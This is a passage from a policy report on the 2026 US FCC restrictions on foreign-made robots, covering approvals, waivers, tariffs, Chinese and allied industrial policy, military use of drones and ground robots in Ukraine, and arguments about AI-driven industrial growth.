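The first approvals came six weeks after the listing, about half the time the first drone approvals took. On September 9 the FCC (2026) exempted four robotic lawn mowers from Husqvarna, the Swedish maker of garden machinery, and gave no end date. According to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026), the decision covers only those products, so a new Husqvarna model would need its own approval.

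Schock (2026), in *US-Saugroboter-Bann*, reports that 13 makers had approvals by October 30, most of them in industrial and logistics robots. Schock took the count from another German website and could not confirm it with an FCC document. If the count is right, robot makers are getting approved faster than drone makers, 18 of whom had approvals after almost nine months. The only vacuum maker on the list is Matic, a Californian start-up, which suggests that American companies cannot assume they will pass the domestic parts test. The big Chinese brands Roborock, Dreame and Ecovacs are not on the list, and it is not publicly known whether they have applied.

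Applications for exemptions close on January 1, 2028, a year before the domestic threshold rises to 75%. A company that makes a robot with 70% American parts has no reason to apply now. But if its next model has the same share in 2029, that robot will fail the test, and it will be too late to apply. The government may extend the deadline, as it extended two of the drone exemptions by a year. If it doesn't, companies near the threshold may benefit from applying early, even though they would have to show the Pentagon their suppliers and investment plans.

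### Robots already on the market

The rule exempts models that the FCC authorised before July 28, 2026, and Ecovacs, Eufy, Narwal and Shark have told Vacuum Wars that their authorised models will stay on sale in the United States. Roborock launched a new flagship vacuum there after showing it at a Berlin trade fair in September, presumably because it had obtained authorisation before the deadline. New Chinese models could therefore keep appearing in American shops for some time after the ban.

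As with drones, makers cannot change the hardware of these older models without special permission, even if they lose a chip supplier or find a weak joint. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued this time on the same day as the listing, allowed software and firmware updates until at least January 1, 2029.

The American chipmaker Intel was the first to get that permission. According to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026), the FCC granted it a one-year waiver on October 22 to prevent "potential disruptions" to chip manufacturing for Intel's customers. The law firm Wiley, in its *Covered List Roundup*, describes that week's waiver as the first to allow hardware changes to an older robot, and expects more waivers while the FCC works on permanent rules. Intel's case shows that a rule meant to protect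 American supply chains can interrupt one within three months, and that the FCC is willing to make exceptions for a large chipmaker. A small company in the same position may find it harder to get the FCC's attention.

Drone exports suggest that the ban could reduce robot imports faster than its terms imply. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% from a year earlier after the drone listing, although older models remained legal. The FCC may not have caused the whole fall, because some American buyers had probably stocked up before the listing and tariffs may have contributed.

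Two other FCC rules affect robots regardless of who makes them. Since October 13, 2026, the FCC has refused to authorise certain devices that contain chips or other "logic-bearing" parts from companies named on the Covered List. Within about a week it had blocked two products with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. The robot entry names no company, so parts from Chinese robot makers count as foreign in the cost calculation but do not disqualify a robot by themselves. Schock adds that from December 2028, only laboratories in the United States or partner countries may test electronics for FCC authorisation. More than 82% of the applications in 2025 relied on tests in China.

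### Tariffs and Congress

The FCC's rule leaves out fixed robot arms and separately sold parts, but a tariff could cover them. The White House's section 232 proclamation of October 28, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), set no tariff, but it ordered talks with trading partners and a report within 180 days. If the talks fail, the president can impose tariffs.

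A tariff on parts would also make the FCC's test harder to pass, because the Buy American rules count import duty as part of a component's cost. The second version of the Ohio robot has $10,400 of foreign parts and an American share of 65.3%. A 25% tariff would raise the cost of those parts to $13,000 and cut the American share to 60%, so the same robot would count as foreign.

Congress has been working on limits on federal purchases of robots. Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) reported in August that the House's annual defence bill includes a provision against humanoid robots from "foreign adversaries", a legal term that includes China. The provision needs the Senate's agreement to become law. Congress put all its main restrictions on Chinese drones into earlier annual defence bills, so this bill is the most likely way for it to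 close the gap that the FCC's rule leaves for government buyers.

### The argument over the rule

Supporters argue that it is cheaper to keep foreign robots out now than to remove them later. *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, compares robots with foreign telecoms equipment, which became deeply embedded in American networks before the government acted. Congress eventually provided nearly $5 billion to help small phone companies replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment. Few American businesses depend on humanoids yet, so the rule is well timed in this respect.

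The foundation also welcomes the "protected commercial market" that the ban gives American manufacturers. For humanoids, that market is small. In the first half of 2026, AgiBot alone shipped more humanoids than all customers outside China received from every maker combined, so the American market cannot give American makers the scale to match Chinese costs. Vacuums and warehouse robots sell in much larger numbers. If the ban brings some of that production to the United States, it could give motor and sensor factories the steady civilian orders that American drone makers never gave them.

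American humanoid makers also have to pay more for parts to comply with the rule. Suppose a company starts with $46,000 of parts, all Chinese, and American replacements cost 2.8 times as much, in line with Morgan Stanley's estimate for Tesla's Optimus. To pass the 65% test, it would have to replace about 40% of the parts by value, raising the total to about $79,000. The increase would be smaller for Tesla, which already designs its own computer, but any American company selling a new humanoid faces some increase. Abroad, where the FCC's rule does not apply, it would compete against robots built with the cheaper parts.

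Makers of household robots have also had to adjust. TechRadar's *First drones, now robot vacuums* reports that the rule seems to have surprised several brands.

University laboratories have relied on Chinese robots because they are cheap and easy to program. They can still buy authorised models, but those designs are frozen. An ageing design may be good enough for research on walking, but is less likely to be good enough for research on hands, where the hardware is improving quickly. American start-ups that write AI software for other companies' robots have the same problem. A ban that helps American manufacturers of robot bodies could therefore slow American work on robot intelligence, unless domestic makers offer comparable machines at prices laboratories can afford.

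Allied producers have the strongest complaint, because the rule treats a robot from South Korea or Germany the same as one from China. Parts from allied countries count as foreign, although the Pentagon's purchasing rules give credit for parts from countries that have defence trade agreements with it. A Boston Dynamics Atlas with Korean-made actuators could therefore fail the rule's requirements, even if the company assembled it in Massachusetts. The International Federation of Robotics, which represents robot makers worldwide, has said only that it is monitoring developments.

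The government already had a model for a narrower rule. The Commerce Department's restrictions on connected cars, from which the robot definition borrows some of its language, apply to software and hardware linked to China or Russia. They take effect for software in model year 2027 and for hardware in 2030, which gives carmakers time to adapt. A similar rule for robots would have left allied suppliers alone and directly addressed the risk that Beijing could give orders to a manufacturer. It would have done less for American factories, which would still have had to compete with Japanese, Korean and European ones.

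## What are China, Europe and US allies in Asia doing?

China is spending public money to build a robot industry and is pressing state bodies to use its products. The European Union sets safety and security rules that apply to robots wherever they come from. Japan and South Korea sell parts and factory robots to both China and the United States, and have started their own humanoid programmes. None of these governments appears to have copied the American ban on new foreign models.

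| Government | To build an industry | To secure the devices | To exclude a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | State funds, purchase discounts, deployment targets, training sites | Safety standards in preparation | Bars products of 46 US companies from state purchasing |
| European Union | Grants for research and adoption | Cyber Resilience Act, Machinery Regulation, AI Act | No EU funding for projects with Chinese inverters; proposal for wider powers |
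| United Kingdom | Research grants, adoption centres | Minimum security rules for consumer devices | None known for robots |
| Japan | Support for AI models that control robots | Voluntary security label | None known for robots |
| South Korea | Humanoid alliance | Official tests of robot vacuums | None known for robots |
| United States | Market protected from new foreign models | Little beyond the ban | New foreign models need an exemption |

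### State money in China

Chinese planners have backed robots for at least a decade. Huanqiu's *补上具身智能发展短板* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, traces national policy from a five-year robot plan in 2016 to guidance on humanoids in 2023. The government's annual work report first named embodied AI as an industry to cultivate in 2025, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for making it a new source of growth, according to the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026). The International Federation of Robotics reports that thousands of regional and sectoral plans now have to follow the national one. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, attribute this priority to Beijing's belief that true dominance in AI will come from systems that act on their own in the physical world.

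Most published totals for state support cover robots of every kind. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of more than $20 billion in grants, loans, tax credits and state-backed venture capital in late 2024 and early 2025. That is about 60% of the $33.4 billion the paper estimates the industry earned in 2024. The true subsidy is smaller, because companies have to repay loans and venture funds receive shares for their money. A national fund announced in March 2025 aims to invest 1 trillion yuan ($137 billion) over 20 years, an average of 50 billion yuan a year, but MERICS notes that the fund also backs other emerging technologies.

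Chinese cities and provinces provide much of the money for robotics. Beijing and Guangzhou have each set up funds of 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion). Shanghai's plan of August 2025 aims for 100 leading companies, 100 uses, 100 competitive products and more than 50 billion yuan of output, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025). The city may pay up to half the cost of a project. In July 2026 it added grants of up to 10 million yuan for using robots in factories and up to 20 million yuan for the first machines of a new kind, according to 中国电子报.

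Governments in China also create demand for robots. Guangzhou began paying 20% of the price of locally made robots in 2014, and Beijing now has a discount programme for humanoids. China Mobile, a state-backed telecoms company, bought $17 million of humanoids in 2025 from suppliers including AgiBot and Unitree, which it partly owned. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that Chinese firms have an incentive to exaggerate their robot purchases to collect subsidies, which is another reason to treat domestic sales figures with care.

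China's largest push to raise demand came in June 2026. Tang (2026) reports in *Training Initiative for Humanoid Robots, Embodied Intelligence* that the industry ministry and the commission that oversees state-owned companies set a target of 10,000 humanoids in commercial use, in more than 100 kinds of work, by the end of the year. That is about a quarter of the 38,000 humanoids that Counterpoint counted worldwide in the first nine months of 2026.

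As part of the drive, a planning form on the Beijing city government's website asks provincial industry departments and centrally owned companies to list each use of robots, the robots' maker and the number they will have in place by November 2026. The form's example is a factory where robots plug test connectors into battery packs carrying several hundred volts. The robots must place each plug to within half a millimetre, take no more than 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time.

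A factory manager would care about those thresholds, so results measured against them would show better than shipment counts whether the robots are useful. But the example involves only ten robots, while the national target requires an average of about 100 per use if there are about 100 uses. PolicyCN's *Real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* describes the drive as a state-led effort to scale up, with quotas for uses. An official who has to fill a quota has a reason to report a robot as deployed even if it saves no labour.

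### Training sites and standards

Chinese governments and companies are also building sites where robots practise tasks in copies of factories, shops and homes while engineers record the results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology counted more than 70 sites in operation at the end of June 2026 and another 46 under construction or planned (CAICT, *具身智能训练场研究报告*, 2026). Local governments in 18 provinces and cities had issued more than 40 policy documents supporting them.

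Closing the data gap would cost roughly 3.5 billion yuan ($525 million), based on figures from CAICT. It cites a calculation that a model capable of general-purpose work would need about 12.7 million hours of data, the output of 21,200 robots each working two hours a day for 300 days. An hour of usable data costs about 275 yuan at a large site where people steer the robots remotely. The total is more than AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026, but modest for a national government. The calculation assumes that robot models improve with data at the same rate as language models, which nobody has shown at this scale.

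The money may not buy much usable data. CAICT, a government research institute, warns that many sites copy the same scenes, produce less data than planned and have no lasting source of income. Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* adds that the early sites followed no common standard, so other platforms cannot use much of what they recorded. Data from the seventy sites could therefore remain split into small collections.

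Common standards are partly meant to solve this. The industry ministry set up a committee for humanoids and embodied AI in December 2025, which published its framework on February 28, 2026 (杨, 2026). One of the committee's six working groups covers safety, from a robot's design to its retirement. In June the committee led the launch of a platform that gives each humanoid a unique identity, so that authorities can trace it from manufacture to recycling (Beijing Municipal Government, *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*, 2026). Grant-Chapman and colleagues say the longer-term goal is to carry Chinese standards into international bodies. If that succeeds, foreign makers may have to redesign their robots to fit rules that Chinese companies helped to write.

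### Official warnings about too many makers

China's government has warned that its humanoid robot industry is crowded. On November 27, 2025, a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, said that China had more than 150 humanoid companies, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She warned that a glut of similar products would leave less room for research, according to China's State Council. The commission promised clearer rules for entering and leaving the market, Fortune (2025) reported. Huanqiu counts over 330 Chinese humanoid models and puts their share of the world's 2025 shipments at 84.7%, a little below the research firms' figures.

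By August 2026 the commission was directly telling local governments not to rush blindly into robotics and to build on their own resources and industrial strengths, according to MLex's *China cautions local governments against indiscriminate robotics investment* (2026). Local governments are keen on robotics because each wants a successful robot company on its own territory. Shanghai alone wants to attract 100 leading firms. The national target for 10,000 working humanoids also gives weak companies a chance of an order, which makes it harder for the commission to reduce their number.

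MERICS finds that many humanoid makers are fighting a price war and losing money in an industry that is not fully ready to sell. Until some fail, these companies have a strong reason to look for customers abroad.

### Beijing's reply to the US robot rule

China objected at once to the American listing of July 28, 2026. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said protectionism would only hurt American companies and consumers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On July 30 the commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" (Xinhua, *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products*, 2026), which followed on August 5.

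- Exports to the United States of drones, drone parts and related technology on China's control list now face strict case-by-case review, with no simplified licences.
- American certification bodies may no longer carry out follow-up factory inspections for the safety mark that many products need in China.
- Nobody in China may do business with Compliance Testing, an American laboratory that Beijing accuses of helping the FCC.
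- The commerce ministry opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that run foreign software.
- Six other American organisations went on the same blacklist as the laboratory, for supporting US sanctions over Xinjiang.

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, named the robot listing among its reasons, but it also complained about earlier FCC measures and Washington's July 31 decision to add more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labour list, so the robot rule explains only part of the package. The ban on dealing with the blacklisted organisations also binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

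None of these measures limits robot exports. China has little reason to restrict them, since AgiBot and Unitree want the sales and American buyers could already get only older models. Its rare-earth licences, which were in force long before the listing, give China more leverage over American robot makers.

The printer investigation more closely parallels American fears about robots. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) calls it China's first national security investigation in foreign trade. The ministry's definition of foreign software covers anything that foreigners developed, tested or maintain. China is thus examining who controls a device's software, which the US robot rule leaves out when it adds up the cost of parts.

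Beijing had already retaliated in June over a different American list, which names Chinese military companies. It banned dual-use exports to ten American entities, including the electric-motor maker Aveox, and barred government purchases of products from 46 American companies. The November meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen brought no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026), and no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

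### Europe's rules for the device

The EU's main security law for connected products is the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. From December 11, 2027, makers may not sell a connected product in the EU with known exploitable flaws or insecure default settings, and they must provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Since September 11, 2026, they have had 24 hours to report a flaw after learning that attackers are exploiting it.

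The act also treats the maker's servers as part of the product if the product needs them to perform one of its functions. This would cover server errors like the one in DJI's Romo vacuum, which its security certification missed. Unitree's use of the same encryption key in every robot would probably break the new rules too.

Two other laws apply to robots wherever they are made. The Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on January 20, 2027, covers machines that move on their own and requires makers to protect them against tampering that could make them dangerous. The AI Act adds requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those requirements to as late as August 2028.

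Even if a Chinese maker met all these requirements, Beijing could still order it to misuse its update system. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses this risk only lightly, by letting national authorities consider "non-technical" factors, such as a foreign government's influence over a supplier. In January 2026 the Commission went further, asking for powers to name countries of concern and restrict their suppliers in critical sectors such as energy and transport. As drafted, those powers might cover a Chinese robot that inspects a power station, but are very unlikely to cover one that cleans a flat.

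In May 2026 the EU took a milder approach to inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. It stopped funding projects that use inverters from "high-risk countries". Global Times' *China firmly opposes EU ban on Chinese inverters* (2026) reports Beijing's complaint that the EU had never before put China in that category. The United States listed inverters and robots on the same day. The European measure covers only inverters, and a company that doesn't want EU money can still buy Chinese ones.

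European robot makers get far less public support than Chinese ones. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 set aside about €1 billion to spread AI through the economy. Robotics shares that sum with many other fields, and the whole sum is smaller than the robotics fund of either Beijing or Guangzhou. Universities and companies are building some of the missing infrastructure, such as RoboGym, a training site for humanoids that the Technical University of Munich runs with the German maker NEURA Robotics.

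MERICS fears that European robot makers will lose ground to Chinese competitors, as Europe's electric-car makers have. It describes a possible future in which German and Japanese components go into Chinese robots, which then make the cars that Germany and Japan used to sell. European manufacturers are already buying Chinese humanoids. Airbus, for example, bought UBTECH's Walker S2 in early 2026 to test it in aircraft production.

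Britain has taken a similar approach on a smaller scale. Since April 2024 it has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices, including household robots from any country, and required makers to state how long they will supply security updates. The government has promised £40 million for centres that help manufacturers adopt robots, and its research agency ARIA is spending £57 million on robot dexterity.

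### Japan and South Korea

Japan is strongest in the parts that Chinese humanoid makers find hardest to replace, and in factory robot arms, made by companies such as Fanuc and Yaskawa. Six Degrees of Robotics' *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy* says that 35% to 45% of China's high-value robot components come from Japan, and interprets a recent Chinese directive as a plan to end that dependence.

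A decade ago China imported nearly three-quarters of its complete factory robots, but by 2024 its own makers supplied 57%. Foreign makers have kept many of their old customers but won few of the new ones. Grant-Chapman and colleagues show that the Chinese share still varies by industry, from 31% in car plants, where Japanese and European companies have long been established, to 80% in food and drink and reportedly 100% in textiles.

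Japan and South Korea are both trying to add humanoids to their existing industrial base. The Japanese government has planned roughly 1 trillion yen (more than $6 billion) of support over five years for domestic AI models, with robot control as one of their main uses. South Korea's industry ministry formed a humanoid alliance with about 40 companies and universities in April 2025 and expects more than 1 trillion won (about $700 million) of public and private investment by 2030. Samsung controls the humanoid maker Rainbow Robotics, Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, and CAICT reports that LG has turned a research campus in Seoul into a training centre for its home robot. South Korea also has a demanding home market, with 1,220 industrial robots per 10,000 workers, compared with 166 in China.

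In September 2025 South Korea's consumer agency and internet security agency published security tests of six robot vacuums on sale. Some Chinese models had flaws that could let a stranger see pictures from inside the home, while Samsung's and LG's did relatively well. The agencies told the makers to fix the flaws and did not seek a ban. There is little other evidence comparing Chinese robots with others, but these tests cover only a few vacuums and are a weak guide to the security of humanoids.

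The US robot listing applies to allies too, "regardless of the nationality of origin", in the FCC's words. Most Japanese robot exports are exempt because they are fixed arms, but the tariffs that the White House threatened in October could apply to them.

Foreign actuators are usually enough to make a humanoid fail the domestic-parts test, so the test pushes Korean companies to move actuator production to the United States, while Japanese reducer makers can go on exporting to American actuator factories. Hyundai announced in 2025 that it would build an American factory able to make 30,000 robots a year, but its robots would also need American-made actuators to pass.

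Congress may set different limits. The House defence bill that Cleary Gottlieb describes would restrict humanoids only if they come from foreign adversaries, so it would cover Unitree but not Korean or Japanese makers.

### Other buyers

Governments with no robot industry to protect have fewer reasons to keep Chinese machines out. Chinese companies supply most of the humanoids sold outside China, but there is little evidence on individual regions. *2026 中国具身智能企业出海全景报告* (2026), a report by the Chinese consultancy EqualOcean on selling embodied AI abroad, describes a turning point in the industry's globalisation. The US listing gives Chinese makers another reason to look for buyers elsewhere.

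The clearest sign of interest in the Gulf is an investment plan that UBTECH announced in 2025. Infini Capital, an investment firm, would provide up to $1 billion in financing, and the two companies would set up a factory and research centre in the Middle East. A local factory could bring Gulf governments jobs and skills that importing robots would not. But an announced factory is weak evidence of sales, and UBTECH has an interest in showing foreign demand.

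Singapore shows why a government might want such robots for its own use. In 2025 the agency that develops technology for its police and rescue services announced a S$100 million humanoid centre that aims to send robots into fires, chemical leaks and other dangerous places. Singapore is short of workers and already has the second-highest density of industrial robots in the world. The plan is evidence of demand for humanoids in Southeast Asia, but not of a preference for Chinese ones.

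Price and availability probably matter more than politics to most of these buyers. American makers ship so few humanoids that a government that preferred an American supplier might have to wait. Grant-Chapman and colleagues expect other countries to rely more on Chinese robots, and warn that developing countries could lose opportunities for growth. Poorer countries have often begun to industrialise by taking over assembly work as wages rose elsewhere. If Chinese factories can automate that work cheaply, less of it will move to poorer countries, and a country that buys Chinese robots to compete will also need China for spare parts and software.

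## What would control of robot supply mean for military power and growth?

Ukraine has built one of the world's largest drone industries since 2022, mostly from parts designed for hobbyists. Its experience is the best evidence that a country with a strong civilian robot industry could use that industry in war. Ground robots now carry much of the Ukrainian army's supplies over the last few miles, but humanoids have no proven military use. The possible effect on economic growth is much larger but much less certain, because it depends on robots that can do most physical work.

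### How hobby drones became weapons

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small racing-style aircraft that a pilot steers through goggles linked to its camera. Soldiers attach an explosive and fly it into the target. Its motors, propellers and flight controller are much like those sold to hobbyists, so volunteers could build the first ones on workbenches, largely from Chinese parts. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, that production started in workshops without conventional factories and passed two million drones a year.

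Output has since grown several times. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. In July 2026 President Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones of all kinds a year and aimed to reach 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) reports an estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for 2026. According to the article, the number of these drones has changed Russian assaults, which used to involve groups of 30 to 50 soldiers. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, so Ukraine alone may now be making more than half that number.

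These are wartime claims, and Ukraine has reasons to impress both its allies and its enemy, but purchasing data support the trend. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That is an increase of almost 270%, not the 370% in the title, and it measures deliveries to one agency, not national production.

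Neither side publishes a full count of its drone losses, but production is a rough guide because an FPV drone normally flies only one attack. An army that depends on foreign drone parts is therefore in much the same position as one that imports its ammunition.

Long-range drones need factories of a more conventional kind. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts Ukrainian output at about 300 a day, or roughly 110,000 a year. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year to exhaust Ukraine's air defences (Katola, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, 2026). Materials matter more for these larger aircraft. Vivdych's *Russia's secret drone math* (2026) describes leaked plans for a carbon-fibre plant that could add 28,000 drone bodies a year by 2029, increasing Russia's output of Shahed-type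 attack drones by 78%.

### What ground robots do in the war

Most ground robots in Ukraine are wheeled or tracked carts that a soldier steers remotely. Ground robot missions rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 31,398 in October, and totalled about 171,000 over the ten months, according to defence ministry counts reported by the news site 24 Канал. Some of the growth may come from more thorough reporting, because units earn points for each confirmed mission that they can spend on equipment.

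Ukraine's ground robots mainly replace people on dangerous journeys. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that supply and evacuation make up about 95% of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, and combat 2%. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. In one rescue, Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, and the seventh brought him back. Losing that many robots to save one soldier is worthwhile only if they are cheap and more are on the way.

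Robots are sometimes used in combat. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot armed with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it attacked targets. According to 24 Канал, Ukrainian troops used 28 ground robots in an autumn assault near Lyman.

Russia also uses and loses many ground robots. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) gives monthly figures for strikes on these robots, which fell from 460 in January to 215 in March and then rose to 511 in August. Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) puts the year's total above 4,000 by late November, but the Ukrainian General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. The ministry's count includes robots that crews can repair or recover, so the General Staff may be counting only confirmed losses. Ukraine gives no comparable total for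 its own robots.

Legged robots have a much smaller military record:

| Force | Wheeled and tracked robots | Robot dogs | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Daily supply and evacuation, some attacks | Scouting trials in 2024 | Trials of American machines |
| Russia | Regular use at the front, much of it for supply | Displayed with a rocket launcher in 2022 | None confirmed |
| China | Exercises | Armed in a 2024 exercise, shown in a 2025 parade | None confirmed |
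| United States | Bomb disposal in Iraq and Afghanistan | Air base patrols, armed trials | Research contracts |

Foundation, an American start-up, says it sent two humanoids to Ukraine for trials in early 2026. Cheung testified in 2025 that the Chinese army was developing drone swarms and "robotic infantry", but this does not show that any unit has such robots. A humanoid would be an odd choice for most of the jobs robots now do at the front, because a cart carries more, costs less and does not have to balance.

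### Which factories could switch to military work?

Camera-drone factories could switch to making attack drones most easily, because both types of drone use the same kinds of motors, circuit boards and radios. Ukraine did not need these factories, since it could buy the parts and assemble the drones itself. China's civilian parts industry therefore matters more than DJI's assembly lines.

Makers of robot lawn mowers and warehouse carts could probably produce military supply robots within months, though they would have to add tougher wheels and jam-resistant radios. Most of the 33 million wheeled robots that Epoch AI counts for 2025 are robot vacuums, which are useless in a trench, but the factories that make them could also make small motors, sensors and circuit boards for other machines. Robot dogs need fewer changes, because an army can mount a camera or weapon on the civilian model. Epoch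 AI estimates world output of robot dogs at about 81,000 in 2025, about 40% of them made by Unitree.

Humanoid robot factories currently make little that an army could use, apart from the robots' joints. Factories that make fixed industrial arms are indirectly useful, because the arms can help make shells, vehicles and more drones.

Car plants are the largest reserve of capacity for making robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that an American car plant could switch to assembling robots in 6 to 10 months, while a new factory would take two years or more. In China, a rushed build of a new factory can take 6 to 9 months. A country that dominates civilian robot production would therefore have a head start in a long war and could widen it quickly.

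Explosives are harder to scale up than drones, and drones without warheads can only scout or carry supplies. American and European production of artillery shells was flat before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and then grew by about 70% a year, much more slowly than Ukraine's drone output.

### The argument for explosive growth

Today a country that builds more factories soon runs short of people to work in them. If AI could do the mental part of almost any job cheaply, and robots could do the physical part, machinery would limit growth instead of labor. Factories can make more machinery, including the robots that run the factories, so growth could become self-reinforcing. Researchers call this an industrial explosion.

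*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast industry could grow if it never ran out of workers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, used US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they own to calculate the fastest rate at which they could all grow together. Binder found that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

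The time a quantity takes to become twice as large is its doubling time. Suppose a robot produces, in one year, net output worth its own cost, after paying for materials, energy and the replacement of worn-out machines. If the owner spends all of that output on new robots, 1,000 robots become 2,000 after a year and 4,000 after two. More generally, if r is a robot's yearly net output as a fraction of its cost, and s is the share reinvested, the number of robots grows by a factor of 1 + rs each year, and

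doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + rs)

| Yearly net output, as a share of the robot's cost | Share reinvested | Doubling time | 1,000 robots after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | All | 1 year | 1,024,000 |
| 100% | Half | 1.7 years | 57,700 |
| 100% | One-fifth | 3.8 years | 6,200 |
| 25% | All | 3.1 years | 9,300 |
| 25% | Half | 5.9 years | 3,200 |

Halving the share of output reinvested leaves the owner with one-eighteenth as many robots after ten years, so willingness to reinvest matters about as much as the quality of the robots. For an economy that reinvests half its output, Binder estimates a doubling time of 20 months, close to the table's 1.7 years.

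If output doubled every year, a country that started two years before an equal rival would have four times the rival's production. Binder expects this advantage to carry over to weapons. If a country with a fifth of world output doubled its output every year while other countries' output stayed flat, it would match the rest of the world combined after two years. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world this way, and whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one.

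SemiAnalysis applies the argument to China, where robots already help to build robots at KUKA's factory in Guangdong. It expects each new robot to lower the cost of the next, which would make China's lead very hard to close. Binder's calculation gives a reason to doubt that robots are decisive. Robots and computer chips make up so little of total output in the model that a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow growth. Most of what an automated economy has to copy is ordinary machinery, buildings and power plants. A country that controlled the robot supply but lacked these would gain little, though China has these as well as robots.

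### What could slow it down

Ores are unlikely to limit robot production, since mining accounts for only about 1% of output in Binder's tables. Refined materials and precision parts are a more immediate constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year. A typical humanoid needs six, so the entire supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, and other industries need reducers too. The true limit may be higher, because companies such as Unitree make their own gears. Denain and Rivière think that after a surge in demand at the end of 2027, a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, while more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Even 15 million robots would equal less than 0.5% of the world's more than 3 billion workers.

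Energy would slow growth further. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two more years to double again. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

Skilled work is harder to model. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the last one. This assumes that a displaced driver can learn to grind precision gears, which takes years of practice. If the remaining tasks need that kind of skill, growth would stall much sooner.

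Limited demand is a weaker objection in the long run. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. But people whose wages have disappeared could not buy those goods unless governments or owners shared the proceeds. Otherwise, much of the demand might come from states that want weapons and companies that want more machines.

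The argument also depends on a kind of AI that Binder says does not exist yet. Without it, robots could take much longer to pay for themselves. In his example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. If the robot works at half a person's speed for eight hours a day, that takes 250 working days, about a year, not counting repairs or supervision.

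### What a buyer loses when support stops

A country that loses its robot supplier can keep using the robots it has until they break, whereas oil is gone once it is burned. How long the robots last depends on which kind of support has stopped. The times below are rough judgements, because no large humanoid fleet has ever been cut off from its maker.

| What stops | What the owner loses | How soon |
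|---|---|---|
| Online services | Speech, planning or remote control that runs on the maker's servers | Hours to days |
| Spare parts | Robots with broken hands or joints | Weeks to months, depending on stocks |
| Software updates | Repairs for newly found security flaws | Months |
| Batteries | Working hours | About a year of full-time use |
| New robots | Growth of the fleet, then replacements | At once for a growing fleet, years for a stable one |

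A robot that relies on its supplier's online services can stop working if the supplier fails. When the American company Embodied ran out of money in late 2024, it warned families that its children's robot, Moxie, would stop working because it needed remote servers to hold a conversation. A supplier can also switch machines off deliberately. In 2022, thieves took John Deere tractors from a Ukrainian dealer to Chechnya, then found that the tractors had been locked remotely.

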